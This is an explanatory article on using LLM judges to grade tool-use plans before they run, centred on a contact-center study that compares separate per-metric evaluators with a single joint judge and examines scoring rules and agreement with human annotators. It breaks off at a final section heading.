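# Separate LLM evaluators for each metric of a tool-use plan, and how their agreement with human annotators compares with a single judge

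## What a tool-use plan is and how a language model grades one

A tool-use plan is an ordered list of steps that a language model writes before it does anything else. Each step names a tool, such as a database query or a document search, gives that tool an instruction in plain words, and lists the earlier steps whose output it needs. Software then runs the steps. Many AI agents work without such a plan, making one tool call and looking at the result before choosing the next. Others plan first. For example, *Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pairs a planner that lays out its tool calls as a dependency graph with a separate executor that carries them out.

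The whole plan exists as text before anything runs, so a grader, often another language model, can evaluate it at that point. A developer can put every criterion into one prompt or give each criterion its own prompt and call. It isn't obvious in advance which approach will come closer to a careful person's judgment of the plan.

The most direct evidence comes from *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026), a study from Observe.AI, which builds AI software for contact centers. The researchers used 600 questions about contact-center data, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of real users' questions. They used 20 to write prompts, 80 to tune the judges and check their grades against people's, and 500 to compare planning models.

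Contact centers suit this work because managers there ask questions that no single lookup can answer. Vepa (2026), in *Observe.AI at ACL 2026*, describes a typical question, which may require figures from a data warehouse, evidence from call transcripts, a comparison of customer segments and then a written recommendation.

### The parts of a plan

Nathan and colleagues write a plan as a sequence of steps, where step k is a triple:

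sₖ = (tₖ, pₖ, Dₖ)

Here tₖ is the tool, pₖ is the instruction to it, and Dₖ is the set of earlier steps that must finish before step k can start. Dₖ may contain only numbers from 1 to k−1. This rules out circular waiting, such as step 3 waiting for step 5 while step 5 waits for step 3.

The resulting structure is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first call has to finish before the second begins. Two steps with no path between them can run at the same time, which can shorten a manager's wait for the answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models as graders of tool calls, uses the same structure. In the contact-center study, a simple validator checks the step numbers before any scoring and rejects a plan whose graph contains a cycle.

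A step's dependency list determines when it can start, and its placeholders mark where output from earlier steps goes. At run time, the system replaces the placeholder (1) with the output of step 1. The placeholder (query) stands for the user's original question, and two others stand for the tool and the instruction of an earlier step. The placeholders must match the dependency list. If step 4 lists step 2 as a dependency but doesn't contain (2), it will wait for step 2 but not use its output.

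There are three tools. The first, T2S (Text-to-SQL), turns an instruction into a database query, runs it on the company's Snowflake data warehouse and returns a summary in words. It suits counts, trends and averages over structured records, such as call dates, quality scores and the reason for a contact. It can't track how sentiment changes during a call, because the warehouse typically holds only one sentiment tag per call.

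The second tool is RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which here searches and analyzes transcripts of conversations between customers and agents. It returns a written answer and a table of topics with the interactions under each. For a broad question, it analyzes a sample of about 200 interactions, and the percentages it gives refer to that sample.

The third tool, LLM, is a plain call to a language model. It merges and reformats results and does light calculation. It is often used to extract a list of call IDs from a RAG table for a later database step to use.

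T2S and RAG overlap, which makes the plans harder to grade. In a contact center, the reasons for a customer's anger may be partly in the database and partly in the transcripts, so a plan that uses only one of them is incomplete but not exactly wrong. Benchmarks for tool use have typically assumed instead that each sub-task has one correct tool.

### One question, two plans

One of the study's examples shows the difference. The question is "What are customers most unhappy about in refund-related calls longer than 30 minutes?" The first plan has two steps.

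| Step | Tool call (instruction condensed) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2S([], "Fetch the IDs of refund-related interactions over 30 minutes") | none |
| 2 | RAG((1), "What are customers most unhappy about?") | 1 |

The final plan, after revision and a check by human annotators, has four.

| Step | Tool call (instruction condensed) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2S([], "Fetch the IDs of refund-related calls over 30 minutes") | none |
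| 2 | RAG((1), "What are customers most unhappy about?") | 1 |
| 3 | T2S((1), "What are customers most unhappy about?") | 1 |
| 4 | LLM("Merge the two outputs to answer (query): first (2), second (3)") | 2, 3 |

The new step 3 searches the database for the same information that step 2 looks for in the transcripts, and step 4 merges the two results. Steps 2 and 3 depend only on step 1, so they can run at the same time. Neither repeats the conditions about refunds and 30 minutes, because the IDs from step 1 already meet them. Repeating those conditions in a T2S instruction can cause unnecessary table joins and even a timeout.

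The revised plan also corrects one word in step 1, changing "interactions" to "calls". The company's records include chats and emails, so the first plan would have answered a slightly different question than the user asked. The automated reviewer passed the step without comment, but a human annotator caught the error.

The annotators considered step 3 an improvement because the database stores a "call driver", a category for why the customer got in touch, which can also reveal causes of unhappiness. But step 1 has already selected the calls whose driver is refunds, so that field may add little. The annotators were following the study's rules, which favor using both tools when both can address a sub-task. A judge's agreement with them therefore reflects both good planning in general and the conventions of one company.

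### Grading before running

Both plans would run, but the two-step version would skip half of the evidence and still return a fluent answer about refund complaints, with no error message. Nathan and colleagues give this as a main reason for inspecting plans directly, since a wrong tool, a bad placeholder or a missing dependency can silently degrade the result.

Grading the final answer would catch some of this, but it mixes the planner's faults with the tools' faults. A sound plan can still lead to a poor answer if T2S writes a bad database query. Grading the plan's text also avoids having to run thousands of queries to compare a few planning models.

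Other researchers separate plan from outcome in a similar way. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), the judge may see the whole record of a run, but its instructions treat any mention of the agent's actions or final answer as an immediate failure. The judge in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) sees only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, and grades whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it. The contact-center study has no run to withhold from the judge.

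A judge that reads only the plan can't detect faulty SQL, a table join that returns no rows, or a delay that makes steps collide. A plan with a high score is sound as written but could still fail when run.

### The reference plan and its lineage

When grading a plan without running it, it helps to have a good plan for comparison. Nathan and colleagues use the term "reference plan" for the best plan for a query, once people have verified it, such as the four-step plan above. A reference-based judge sees the reference plan, while a reference-free judge sees only the query and the candidate plan.

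The reference plan is the last plan in a lineage, a series of revisions ordered from weakest to best and produced by an automated loop. One prompt has a model check a single step and tag its faults, such as "incorrect tool" or "repeated detail". A second prompt has a model edit the plan to fix those faults, then repair anything the edit broke in later steps, such as step numbers that no longer match. The loop goes through the plan step by step and stops when a full pass changes nothing, or after four passes. Every distinct version goes into the lineage, and people review the last one.

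For the 20 prompt-writing queries and the 80 validation queries, human annotators filled both of these roles so that the lineages would rest on human decisions. In the refund example, their version of the lineage contains three distinct plans: the original two-step plan, the same plan with "calls" in place of "interactions", and the four-step plan.

Unlike in the refund example, better plans were shorter on average across the validation queries. The first plans averaged 5.4 steps and the best plans averaged 4.8.

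Reference plans take human labor and exist only for queries prepared in advance. A reference-based judge can therefore compare planning models on a fixed test set, but it can't grade the plan for a question a customer has just typed.

### Three ways to set up the judge

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output. It applies a rubric, a written set of metrics and scoring rules that human annotators can also use.

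A rubric for plans needs several metrics because a plan can fail in one way and not in others. Verma and colleagues list four kinds of failure: the wrong tool, badly formed arguments, the wrong order, and part of the user's question left uncovered. They point out that a judge may detect one of these reliably and miss another. The two-step refund plan, for example, has correct dependencies and tools that suit their instructions, but it leaves out a source that the annotators wanted.

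With separate evaluators, each metric has its own prompt and its own model call. The contact-center study uses seven metrics, so grading one plan takes seven calls. For example, the evaluator for dependencies gets rules and worked examples about dependencies and returns an explanation and a score for that metric alone. Grading one model's plans for all 500 test queries takes 3,500 calls, compared with 500 if a single prompt covered all seven metrics. The study's term for this design is "deconstructed".

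A joint prompt gives the model the definitions of all the metrics in one call, and the model returns a score and its reasons for each. This is the study's "single" design. Verma and colleagues also use a joint prompt. Their judge returns one JSON object (a structured text format) with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and a one-sentence justification for each of the four metrics, plus an overall assessment.

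An overall judge gives one quality rating for the entire plan, a design Nathan and colleagues call "one-shot". Their judge calculates the share of the candidate's steps that appear in the reference plan (precision) and the share of the reference plan's steps that appear in the candidate (recall). It then converts the harmonic mean of the two, F1, into one of seven labels. A plan with an F1 above 95% is rated "Extremely Good", above 85% "Very Good", above 75% "Good" and above 60% "Acceptable", with three grades of bad below that. The judge also checks format, dependencies and placeholders, and gives the lowest label to any plan that a program can't parse.

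The refund plans show how much the rating depends on which steps count as matches. If both steps of the first plan count, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%, which makes the plan "Acceptable". If step 1 doesn't count, because it fetches interactions where the reference plan fetches calls, F1 drops to 33%, or "Very Bad". The study's record for this plan shows a score of 81.5 and the label "Good". The difference could arise because the language model does the matching itself, with no code to check its count, or because its prompt presents the thresholds as guidelines for a rating that can be subjective.

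The phrase "a single holistic judge" can mean either the joint prompt, which scores every metric in one call, or the overall judge, which gives one verdict and no metric scores to compare with the separate evaluators'. Nathan and colleagues tested separate evaluators against the joint prompt, with and without the reference plan, using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, as the judge. Both designs had to reproduce the order in which human annotators had ranked the three best plans of a lineage, one metric at a time.

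The overall judge instead had to label one plan per query, choosing the same one of seven labels that people had chosen. Labeling one plan and ordering three plans on one metric take different skills and have different odds of success by chance, so a higher figure for one design doesn't make it the better judge.

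## Writing a separate evaluator for each metric

Nathan and colleagues score six of their seven metrics in the same way. The score is the number of steps in the plan minus the number of violations, scaled to the metric's maximum:

points = maximum × (steps − violations) / steps

One violation on a 20-point metric lowers the score by 2 points in a ten-step plan and by 10 points in a two-step plan, which makes plans of different lengths awkward to compare. If a reviser splits one sound step of a four-step plan in two and leaves a faulty step unchanged, the score rises from 15 to 16, but a person ranking the two versions might well call them equal.

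The rules are also unclear about what to count. In the study's appendix, each step passes or fails, but the prompts for format and redundancy subtract the total number of violations. A step with two broken placeholders could therefore lower the score twice as much as a step with one, and a short plan with enough faults could score below zero. Counting failed steps is safer for anyone who reuses the prompts.

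The paper describes all seven evaluators as reference-based, but the published prompts for dependency, format and redundancy include only the candidate plan. The other four prompts also include the reference plan. Those for tool-prompt alignment and tool-usage completeness add descriptions of the tools, and only the query-adherence prompt includes the user's question.

### Dependency, format and redundancy

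The dependency evaluator grades each step's dependency list. A list is wrong if it omits a step that the current one needs or includes one that it doesn't need. Each step with a wrong list counts as one violation. The judge has to read a step's instruction to tell which earlier results the step needs, even though, according to the prompt, nothing in the plan except the dependency lists is relevant. It must still fault only the list, not the instruction.

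The format metric covers whether software could read the plan and fill in its placeholders. A plan violates it if stray quotation marks or unmatched parentheses stop the text from parsing as JSON. A dependent step also fails if its placeholder is missing or malformed, such as (1, 2) where the system expects (1) and (2). A step that mentions the user's question must contain the (query) placeholder. The prompt especially emphasizes LLM steps, where placeholders sit inside the instruction and are easy to leave out. In T2S and RAG calls, placeholders have their own slot.

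A JSON error is hard to score by counting steps, because it affects the whole plan. If it counts as one violation, a ten-step plan that no program can read still gets 18 points out of 20. The study's overall judge instead gives any such plan the lowest label.

The redundancy evaluator checks for two faults. The first fault is a T2S instruction that repeats a condition an earlier step has already applied. For example, step 1 fetches calls about delivery delays, and step 2 takes those calls but again specifies "for the calls with delivery delay". This check applies only to T2S steps, and a phrase like "in these calls" doesn't count as a fault. The second fault is an ignored step, whose output never reaches the final step.

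The appendix describes the metric more broadly, as covering any duplicated work. But under the prompt's rules, a plan could send RAG the same question twice without penalty, as long as the final step used both answers.

### Step executability and tool-prompt alignment

For step executability, the judge must assume that everything in the instruction is within the tool's abilities and decide only whether the tool could do it all in one go. A RAG instruction is allowed only one request. The appendix gives "How did sentiment change and what did agents do?" as an example of a failure, because RAG often answers such double questions incompletely.

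For T2S, the judge counts trigger phrases, which are three groups of terms for things the database stores: call drivers, "moments" (events such as an escalation or a transfer) and quality-assurance scores. Similar phrases also count. **A T2S step with more than three trigger phrases is not executable in one go.** A request for call IDs doesn't count toward the total, and simple arithmetic such as a mean is fine. The threshold exists because a complex instruction becomes a heavy SQL query, which may exceed Snowflake's time limit. The judge doesn't check LLM steps.

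A fixed limit gives the judge something definite to count, but the count depends on what qualifies as a phrase. The appendix's example of an overloaded T2S instruction is a request for trends in sentiment scores, by main call driver, over the past six months. Sentiment, call driver and the six-month period make three phrases, which is within the limit, though "trends" may be a fourth. Readers can't check, because the published prompt has variable names in place of the phrase lists. A developer with a different database would need new lists anyway, and would have to test how much one query can handle.

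Tool-prompt alignment checks whether each step uses a tool that can do the kind of work the step requires. The judge compares each instruction with the tool descriptions, and the step fails if the tool can't do every part of the instruction. Typical faults include using T2S to detect a change of sentiment during a call, using RAG to filter calls by length, and using a plain LLM call to look up agents' quality scores. T2S is the right tool for call lengths and quality scores.

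### Query adherence and tool-usage completeness

Query adherence is the only metric that isn't a count of steps. The judge decides whether the plan's final output would answer the user's question, and gives 1 for a complete answer, 0.5 for an answer with gaps or flaws, and 0 for an irrelevant plan. It must ignore the choice of tools and the format, and assume that every step returns what its instruction describes. The score therefore depends only on how the instructions are worded and how results pass between steps.

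In the prompt, the field names "call_ids" and "interaction_ids" are interchangeable, but calls and interactions are not. An instruction to fetch "interaction_ids of calls" is therefore suitable for a question about calls, but one to fetch "call_ids of interactions" is not.

With only three possible scores, the metric can't show small improvements. A plan that misses one detail and one that misses half of the question may both get 0.5, and a revision that fixes only some of the gaps will get the same score as the previous version.

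Tool-usage completeness deals with the overlap between T2S and RAG. The judge looks through the reference plan for two steps with the same instruction but different tools, such as steps 2 and 3 of the final refund plan. The outcome depends on what it finds:

| Reference plan | Candidate plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No such pair | Anything | Full marks |
| Has a pair | Both steps | No violation |
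| Has a pair | One of the two | Violation |
| Has a pair | Neither | No violation |

In the last row, a plan that skips a sub-task scores higher than one that half covers it. Skipping a sub-task should already lower the plan's score for query adherence, and this rule avoids penalizing it twice.

The paper is inconsistent about questions whose reference plan has no such pair. The prompt gives every candidate full marks on them, but an appendix describes the metric as not applicable, with a score of "NA". If many questions have no pair, including their automatic full marks in the average will hide how a planning model does on the questions that do need both tools.

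### How the prompts keep the metrics apart

The prompts include assumptions so that each fault lowers the score on only one metric. In another lineage from the study, for example, the user asks about unresolved calls in which the customer's sentiment went from negative to positive, and wants to compare agents' quality scores for resolution procedures with their scores for professionalism.

The first plan for this question has a single T2S step to filter by both unresolved status and change in sentiment. T2S cannot filter by change in sentiment, so the step fails on tool-prompt alignment. The executability judge must assume that T2S can do this filtering and consider only whether the instruction is too long. The query-adherence judge must assume that the step works and consider only whether its output would answer the question. If all three judges follow their instructions, the wrong choice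 of tool lowers only the alignment score.

The second plan moves the sentiment change to RAG, then passes RAG's table of results to T2S, which needs a list of call IDs and can't accept a table. None of the seven prompts explicitly covers this fault. The plan can still list the right dependencies, include the placeholder and choose the correct tool for quality scores, and the query adherence metric assumes that the step runs. The alignment judge might notice the problem from the tool descriptions, but a specific rule would catch it more reliably.

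The third plan adds an LLM step that extracts the IDs and then fetches the quality scores, but it never compares the scores, a problem that falls under query adherence. The final plan ends with an LLM step that compares them.

The metrics still overlap, most clearly on placeholders, which the format prompt covers in detail. The dependency prompt limits the judge to the lists, but the appendix also counts missing and incorrect placeholders under dependency. If the last step of the four-step refund plan lost its placeholder (3), the plan should lose 5 of the 20 points for format under the prompts, and it would lose another 2.5 of the 10 points for dependency under the appendix's definitions. Even a judge that follows the dependency prompt could deduct those 2.5 points, by reasoning that a step which never uses output (3) doesn't need to wait for step 3.

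Two judges can also penalize the same missing dependency. If the last refund step kept its placeholder (3) but left step 3 off its dependency list, the dependency judge would fault the last step. The redundancy judge, which looks for unused steps, would find step 3 on no dependency list and mark it as redundant.

Some double penalties are fair. A RAG instruction that asks two things, one of them outside RAG's abilities, has two faults, so it fails on both executability and alignment. In one case, the prompts conflict without penalizing a step twice. If the last step refers to "the query" but has no (query) placeholder, it violates the format, but the query-adherence judge may accept it as long as its instruction describes the question well.

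### Scoring the first refund plan

The two-step refund plan, which uses T2S to fetch the interactions and then queries RAG about customers' complaints, is short enough to score by hand. The table compares the scores from a strict application of the rules with those Nathan and colleagues published. The maximum scores are the weights they fitted to their validation data.

| Metric | Maximum | By hand | Published |
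|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Step executability | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Query adherence | 15 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Dependency | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 87.5 | 79.5 |

The plan has no violations on four of the metrics. Step 2 correctly lists step 1 as its only dependency and contains the matching placeholder in the right format. The only T2S step comes first, so it has no earlier condition to repeat, and the plan uses the output of both steps. On tool-usage completeness, the plan has the RAG half of the reference plan's pair but not the T2S half, which is one violation in two steps, or 5 points.

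The published 7.5 for step executability means that one of the two steps failed, and it's hard to see which. Step 1 has two conditions (a refund-related call driver and a minimum duration), so it is below the limit of three trigger phrases. Step 2 contains one question. The final plan keeps both steps, changing only "interactions" to "calls", and gets the full 15 points.

The 15 points for tool-prompt alignment are inconsistent with the stated rules, under which a two-step plan can score only 0, 10 or 20. When checked by hand, both steps pass, because the database holds call drivers and durations, and RAG is suited to finding out why customers are unhappy.

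The 12 points for query adherence are also impossible, because they correspond to a score of 0.8 and the only allowed scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, which convert to 0, 7.5 and 15 points. The strict score is 7.5, because the user asked about calls and the plan fetches all interactions. A lenient judge might overlook this and give 15, which would bring the hand-calculated total to 95.

The paper doesn't explain these scores. The judge may have given partial credit without being told to, or the example may date from an earlier version of the rubric. Or the judge may have marked the candidate down for lacking the second source in the reference plan, even though tool choice isn't supposed to affect query adherence.

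A small change would rule out impossible scores. The judge could list only the failed steps by number, with a reason for each, and a program could do the subtraction and scaling. This list would also show a developer which step of the refund plan the executability judge had marked as failing. For query adherence, the program could reject any value other than 0, 0.5 or 1 and ask the judge again, as the study already does when a response is in the wrong format.

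### What ordinary code can check

The refund plan's full marks for format depend on a generous reading, because the plan as printed in the paper isn't valid JSON. Its step numbers and tool calls lack quotation marks, as do those in the format prompt's template. Another plan in the paper has the quotation marks, so the printed refund plan may be a simplified version. A JSON parser would check the format instantly and give the same definite answer every time.

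Several other parts of the rubric are equally mechanical. Besides checking for cycles, as the study's validator does, code can compare each step's dependency list with its placeholders. Let Dₖ be the set of steps on step k's list, as before, and let Rₖ be the set of step numbers that appear in its placeholders. The two sets should be equal:

- If a number is in Rₖ but not in Dₖ, step k uses a result that it doesn't wait for, and may start before that result exists.
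- If a number is in Dₖ but not in Rₖ, step k waits for a result that it never uses.

A program can find ignored steps just as easily by starting at the last step, following the dependency lists backward and flagging every step it doesn't reach. A similar rule would catch the fault that the seven prompts miss by flagging any T2S step that takes its call IDs directly from a RAG step.

Nathan and colleagues use some code of this kind. Their pipeline validates JSON, returns structured error messages that help a model repair its output, and applies strict placeholder checks. But they leave the scores for format, dependency and redundancy to a language model. A developer starting from scratch could compute most of the format score in code, and part of the dependency and redundancy scores.

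Code can't do all of the evaluation, because the instructions are in ordinary language. Suppose an LLM step says "compare the two sets of scores" but has no placeholders and an empty dependency list. The placeholders and dependencies match because there are none of either, but the step is still broken. A person or a model has to recognize that it needs two earlier results. They also have to judge whether a T2S instruction repeats an earlier condition in different words, whether a tool can do a task, and whether the whole plan answers the question.

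Code could only partly evaluate two of the metrics. It could count the exact trigger phrases in a T2S instruction but would miss the similar phrases that the judge is supposed to include. For tool-usage completeness, it could find pairs of steps with identical instructions, but not pairs in which the planner had reworded one of the instructions.

Verma and colleagues went further and wrote formulas for all four of their metrics, which is possible because every task in their benchmark comes with a list of the expected tool calls. If G is the set of tools in the candidate plan and E is the set of expected tools, their score for tool selection is:

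1 − (number of extra tools + number of missing tools) / number of tools in E

A result below zero counts as zero. Query coverage is the share of the tools in E that also appear in G. Sequence accuracy is the share of positions in the expected sequence of calls where the candidate has the same tool. For parameter structure, a call gets 1 if its argument names match exactly, 0.5 if it has all the right names plus extra ones, and 0 if any are missing.

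In the refund example, the first plan uses T2S and RAG, while the final plan uses T2S, RAG, T2S again and LLM. Tool selection and query coverage are both 0.67, only because the first plan has no LLM step. The missing second T2S step doesn't affect either score, since T2S already appears in step 1. Sequence accuracy is 0.5 because two of the four positions match. Changing "interactions" to "calls" is the correction that makes the plan answer the right question, but it wouldn't change any of these scores because the formulas compare only tool names.

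The formulas suit the benchmark they came from, where each task offers between 8 and 19 tools with typed arguments, and the tool and argument names convey much of the meaning. The contact-center plans have only three tools, and most of the meaning is in the instructions.

### What other plan judges measure

The metrics differ in the same way. One of Verma and colleagues' four metrics, parameter structure, has no direct counterpart among the seven. Their judge must ignore argument values and accept any placeholder or symbolic value as valid, whereas bad placeholders are among the main things the contact-center format evaluator checks for. The benchmark also has no metric for redundancy, so a repeated call matters only if it affects one of the four scores.

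The two rubrics also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. Verma and colleagues tell their judge to begin each metric at 1 and take marks off only for a clear structural violation. The contact-center evaluators also start from full marks, subtracting violations from the number of steps, but their prompts don't include an instruction to be lenient when in doubt.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, from researchers at the data company Snowflake and elsewhere, also uses seven metrics, each with its own judge. Most of them concern what an agent does during a run, such as whether it sticks to its plan, calls tools correctly and avoids wasted effort. Only one judge scores the quality of the written plan, from 0 to 3. This score covers much of what Nathan and colleagues divide among their evaluators, including whether the plan addresses the question, contains unnecessary steps and gives each tool a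 task it can do. Scoring a plan this way takes one call, but a developer who sees a score of 1 has to read the judge's explanation to find out what went wrong.

Snowflake's prompt for the tool-selection judge lists faults to ignore and names the judge responsible for each. For example, it assigns wrong arguments to the tool-calling judge and needless retries to the execution-efficiency judge. The contact-center prompts also specify what to ignore, but rarely which judge is responsible for it. Adding a line to the dependency prompt that assigns missing placeholders to the format evaluator would remove the clearest overlap between the seven metrics. Such lists don't prevent every overlap, though. Snowflake's plan-quality judge also considers whether the plan picks the right tools, which is close to what the tool-selection judge evaluates.

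*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* uses three measures: plan quality, plan adherence and plan-order faithfulness. Only plan quality can apply before a run. When a general-purpose agent carries out a plan, a rule-based program checks the order of the steps. It removes text that doesn't describe an action, matches each remaining step to the agent's actions and passes the run only if every step appears in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The contact-center rubric doesn't need a measure of order, because its software takes the order of the steps directly from the dependency lists. An error in a list therefore becomes an error in the run, which is a good reason to grade the lists separately.

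## Collecting human rankings and measuring agreement with them

To check an evaluator, a developer needs human judgments of the same plans on the same metric. Nathan and colleagues collected rankings instead of scores, which avoids disagreements over whether a plan deserves 12 points or 15. For each query, annotators ranked the three best plans in the lineage on each of the seven metrics. The 80 validation queries gave 80 × 3 × 7 = 1,680 items, each of them one plan's rank on one metric.

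Two annotators from an in-house team labeled every item independently, and a third, more senior annotator settled their disagreements. The same team revised the plans by hand to build the lineages. An annotator who had repaired a plan's dependencies would know which version was supposed to be better, and the published protocol has no step that hides the order of the plans. Knowing the intended order could raise agreement between annotators without making their rankings more accurate.

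Outsiders who don't know the company's conventions might rank the same plans differently. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures LLM judges against each population of annotators separately, to test whether the choice of annotators changes the result.

Under the guidelines, annotators rank each metric independently and don't have to keep their rankings consistent across metrics. Separate evaluators work in a similar way. Without this instruction, annotators' general impression of a plan might have influenced their rankings on every metric (the halo effect), and a joint prompt with the same bias might have matched them better. Independent rankings are still the right labels for a developer who wants to know which part of a plan failed. But agreement with them measures how close each design comes to judgments made one metric at a time, and people may not judge plans that way without these instructions.

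A separate evaluator sees only one rubric, while an annotator knows all seven and ranks the same three plans on each of them. An annotator's ranking on one metric probably has some influence on their rankings on the others, despite the instruction.

### Triplet ranking agreement

The evaluator scores the same three plans, and the researchers convert its scores into an order. Triplet ranking agreement is how often this order matches the human one on a given metric, with ties allowed. Nathan and colleagues define a match to mean that if the humans' order is a ≤ b ≤ c, the evaluator's order is also a ≤ b ≤ c.

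For example, the refund lineage has three plans: the original two-step plan (A), the version with "calls" in place of "interactions" (B), and the four-step plan (C). A person who follows the rubric for tool-usage completeness would rank A and B equal, because both lack the second source, and put C above them. The table shows four sets of scores that a judge might give and three ways to count the result.

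| Judge's scores for A, B, C | A ≤ B ≤ C holds | Pairs with the same relation as the humans' | All three pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 10 | yes | 3 of 3 | yes |
| 5, 10, 10 | yes | 1 of 3 | no |
| 10, 5, 10 | no | 1 of 3 | no |
| 10, 10, 10 | yes | 1 of 3 | no |

The judge in the second row gives a higher score to a change of wording that has nothing to do with tool coverage and no credit for the missing source, yet it passes the one-line definition. The judge in the third row breaks the human tie in the other direction and fails only because A comes before B in the formula. The humans ranked A and B equal, so B ≤ A ≤ C describes their ranking just as well. With that formula, the third row passes and the second fails.

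The last row is more worrying because a judge that gives every plan full marks always satisfies a ≤ b ≤ c, so it would reach 100% on every metric without reading the plans.

The definition also doesn't make clear whether agreement is counted by pair or by triplet. It describes a match for a whole triplet, but the researchers report the percentage of correct inequalities, which suggests pairs. If neither the humans nor the judge ever tie, a random judge gets half of the pairs right but only one in six triplets, because three plans have six possible orders. An agreement of 60% would therefore be poor for pairs but quite good for triplets.

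Ties in the judge's scores change these baselines. Suppose the humans rank three plans in strict order on query adherence, and a judge gives each plan a random score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 27 possible sets of scores, ten (37%) match the human order if ties count as agreement, but only one (under 4%) matches if they don't. For a single pair of plans, the chances are two in three with ties allowed and one in three without.

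Ties in the human rankings probably matter even more. Scoring the refund lineage by hand gives a three-way tie on five of the seven metrics, since the revisions affect only query adherence and tool-usage completeness. Of the 21 pairs (three for each metric), 17 are ties. A judge that always declared a tie would therefore get 81% of the pairs right, even under a rule that requires exactly the same relation. This is only one lineage, but a typical revision fixes one or two faults, so neighboring plans should often tie on most metrics. It would be worth reporting the always-tie score next to the real judge's.

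The paper doesn't fully explain how the researchers calculated agreement, but the published percentages allow two guesses. Five of the seven figures for separate evaluators without a reference plan are multiples of 1/153, to two decimal places. Fifty-one triplets with three pairs each make 153 pairs, so the researchers probably counted pairs and may have left out some of the 80 queries. The joint prompt's lowest figure is about 12%. Random scores would do far better than that if evaluators weren't penalized for scoring two plans differently when humans had tied them, so the calculation probably treated at least some of these cases as errors.

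Anyone repeating the test can avoid the problem by recording, for each pair, whether the humans and the judge each put the first plan above, below or level with the second, and counting a match only when the two agree. It also helps to report results separately for the pairs that humans tied. Those results show how often the judge reports a difference where people see none. Results for the remaining pairs show whether it detects the differences that people see.

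### How far the two annotators agreed

The two annotators gave the same label on 90.9% of the 1,680 items. They would have agreed on some of these by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Nathan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.85. They don't report the chance agreement, but it follows from the formula:

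pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.909 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.49

Without ties, chance agreement would be only 33%, because each annotator would use first, second and third place equally often. A figure near 49% means one label was much more common than the others. For example, if both annotators gave first place to 65% of the plans, second to 25% and third to 10%, chance agreement would be 0.65² + 0.25² + 0.10², or 0.495. Frequent ties for first place would have this effect, which fits the refund example.

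Kappa depends heavily on this chance level. Raw agreement of 90.9% gives a kappa of 0.86 if chance agreement is one third, but 0.70 if it is 70%. On a metric such as format, where most of the best plans may have no errors, two annotators could agree almost every time and still have a low kappa, so it's better to report the raw percentage as well, as the study does.

The figure of 0.82 pools all seven metrics, and Nathan and colleagues don't break it down. The annotators may have agreed on nearly every dependency ranking and much less often on step executability. Without the breakdown, a developer can't tell whether an evaluator is weak because its prompt is bad or because people also disagree on that metric. If two people regularly disagree about whether an instruction is too complex for one query, the developer needs to improve the rubric before the prompt.

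The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. It's about as wide as 1,680 independent items would give, but the items come from only 80 queries, with 21 items each, and one confusing query can cause many disagreements at once. If the 21 items for each query were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two extremes.

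The researchers calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies. They resampled individual items, but resampling whole queries, with all of their items, would have accounted for the overlap. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) resampled whole submissions, 135 in all, to validate the judge that scored one of its three measures.

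### A yardstick, not a ceiling

A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the 90.9% agreement between annotators isn't an upper limit for a judge. Suppose that each label is either right or wrong, and that each annotator is right 95% of the time, independently of the other. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with each of them 95% of the time. If a third, equally accurate annotator settled the disagreements, that judge would match the final labels about 99% of the time.

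In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing software designs, two people independently checked 852 rubric criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them (kappa 0.75). A single LLM verdict agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average. *SLR-Eval* also took the majority of nine verdicts, three from each of three models. This majority matched the two people on 95.8% of the 763 criteria where they agreed with each other.

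*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, in which 54 language models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers and three trained annotators scored the same answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.801. Five models had a slightly higher average kappa with the annotators, up to 0.813. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge in the contact-center study, had 0.768. Checking an answer against a reference is probably simpler than checking a plan's dependencies, so this shows only that Claude Sonnet 4 can come close to human agreement on a suitable task.

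Agreeing with humans as well as they agree with each other doesn't prove that a judge is sound, either. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an LLM judge to classify how models respond when users disagree with them. On the hardest label, which has four categories, the judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, and kappa between two humans was 0.54. But on the responses where both humans chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%. A developer of plan evaluators could also test the judge on the items where both humans agree, since the two annotators agreed on about nine items in ten.

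The 90.9% also can't be compared directly with the judges' results, because it is the share of identical ranks, while theirs measure triplet ranking agreement. Nathan and colleagues could have reported triplet ranking agreement between their two annotators beside the judges' figures. They did something similar for another judge, which picks the best of three final answers to a query. On 80 queries, two annotators agreed on the winner 82.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. The judge agreed with the adjudicated choice 80.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65.

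### What a matching order leaves untested

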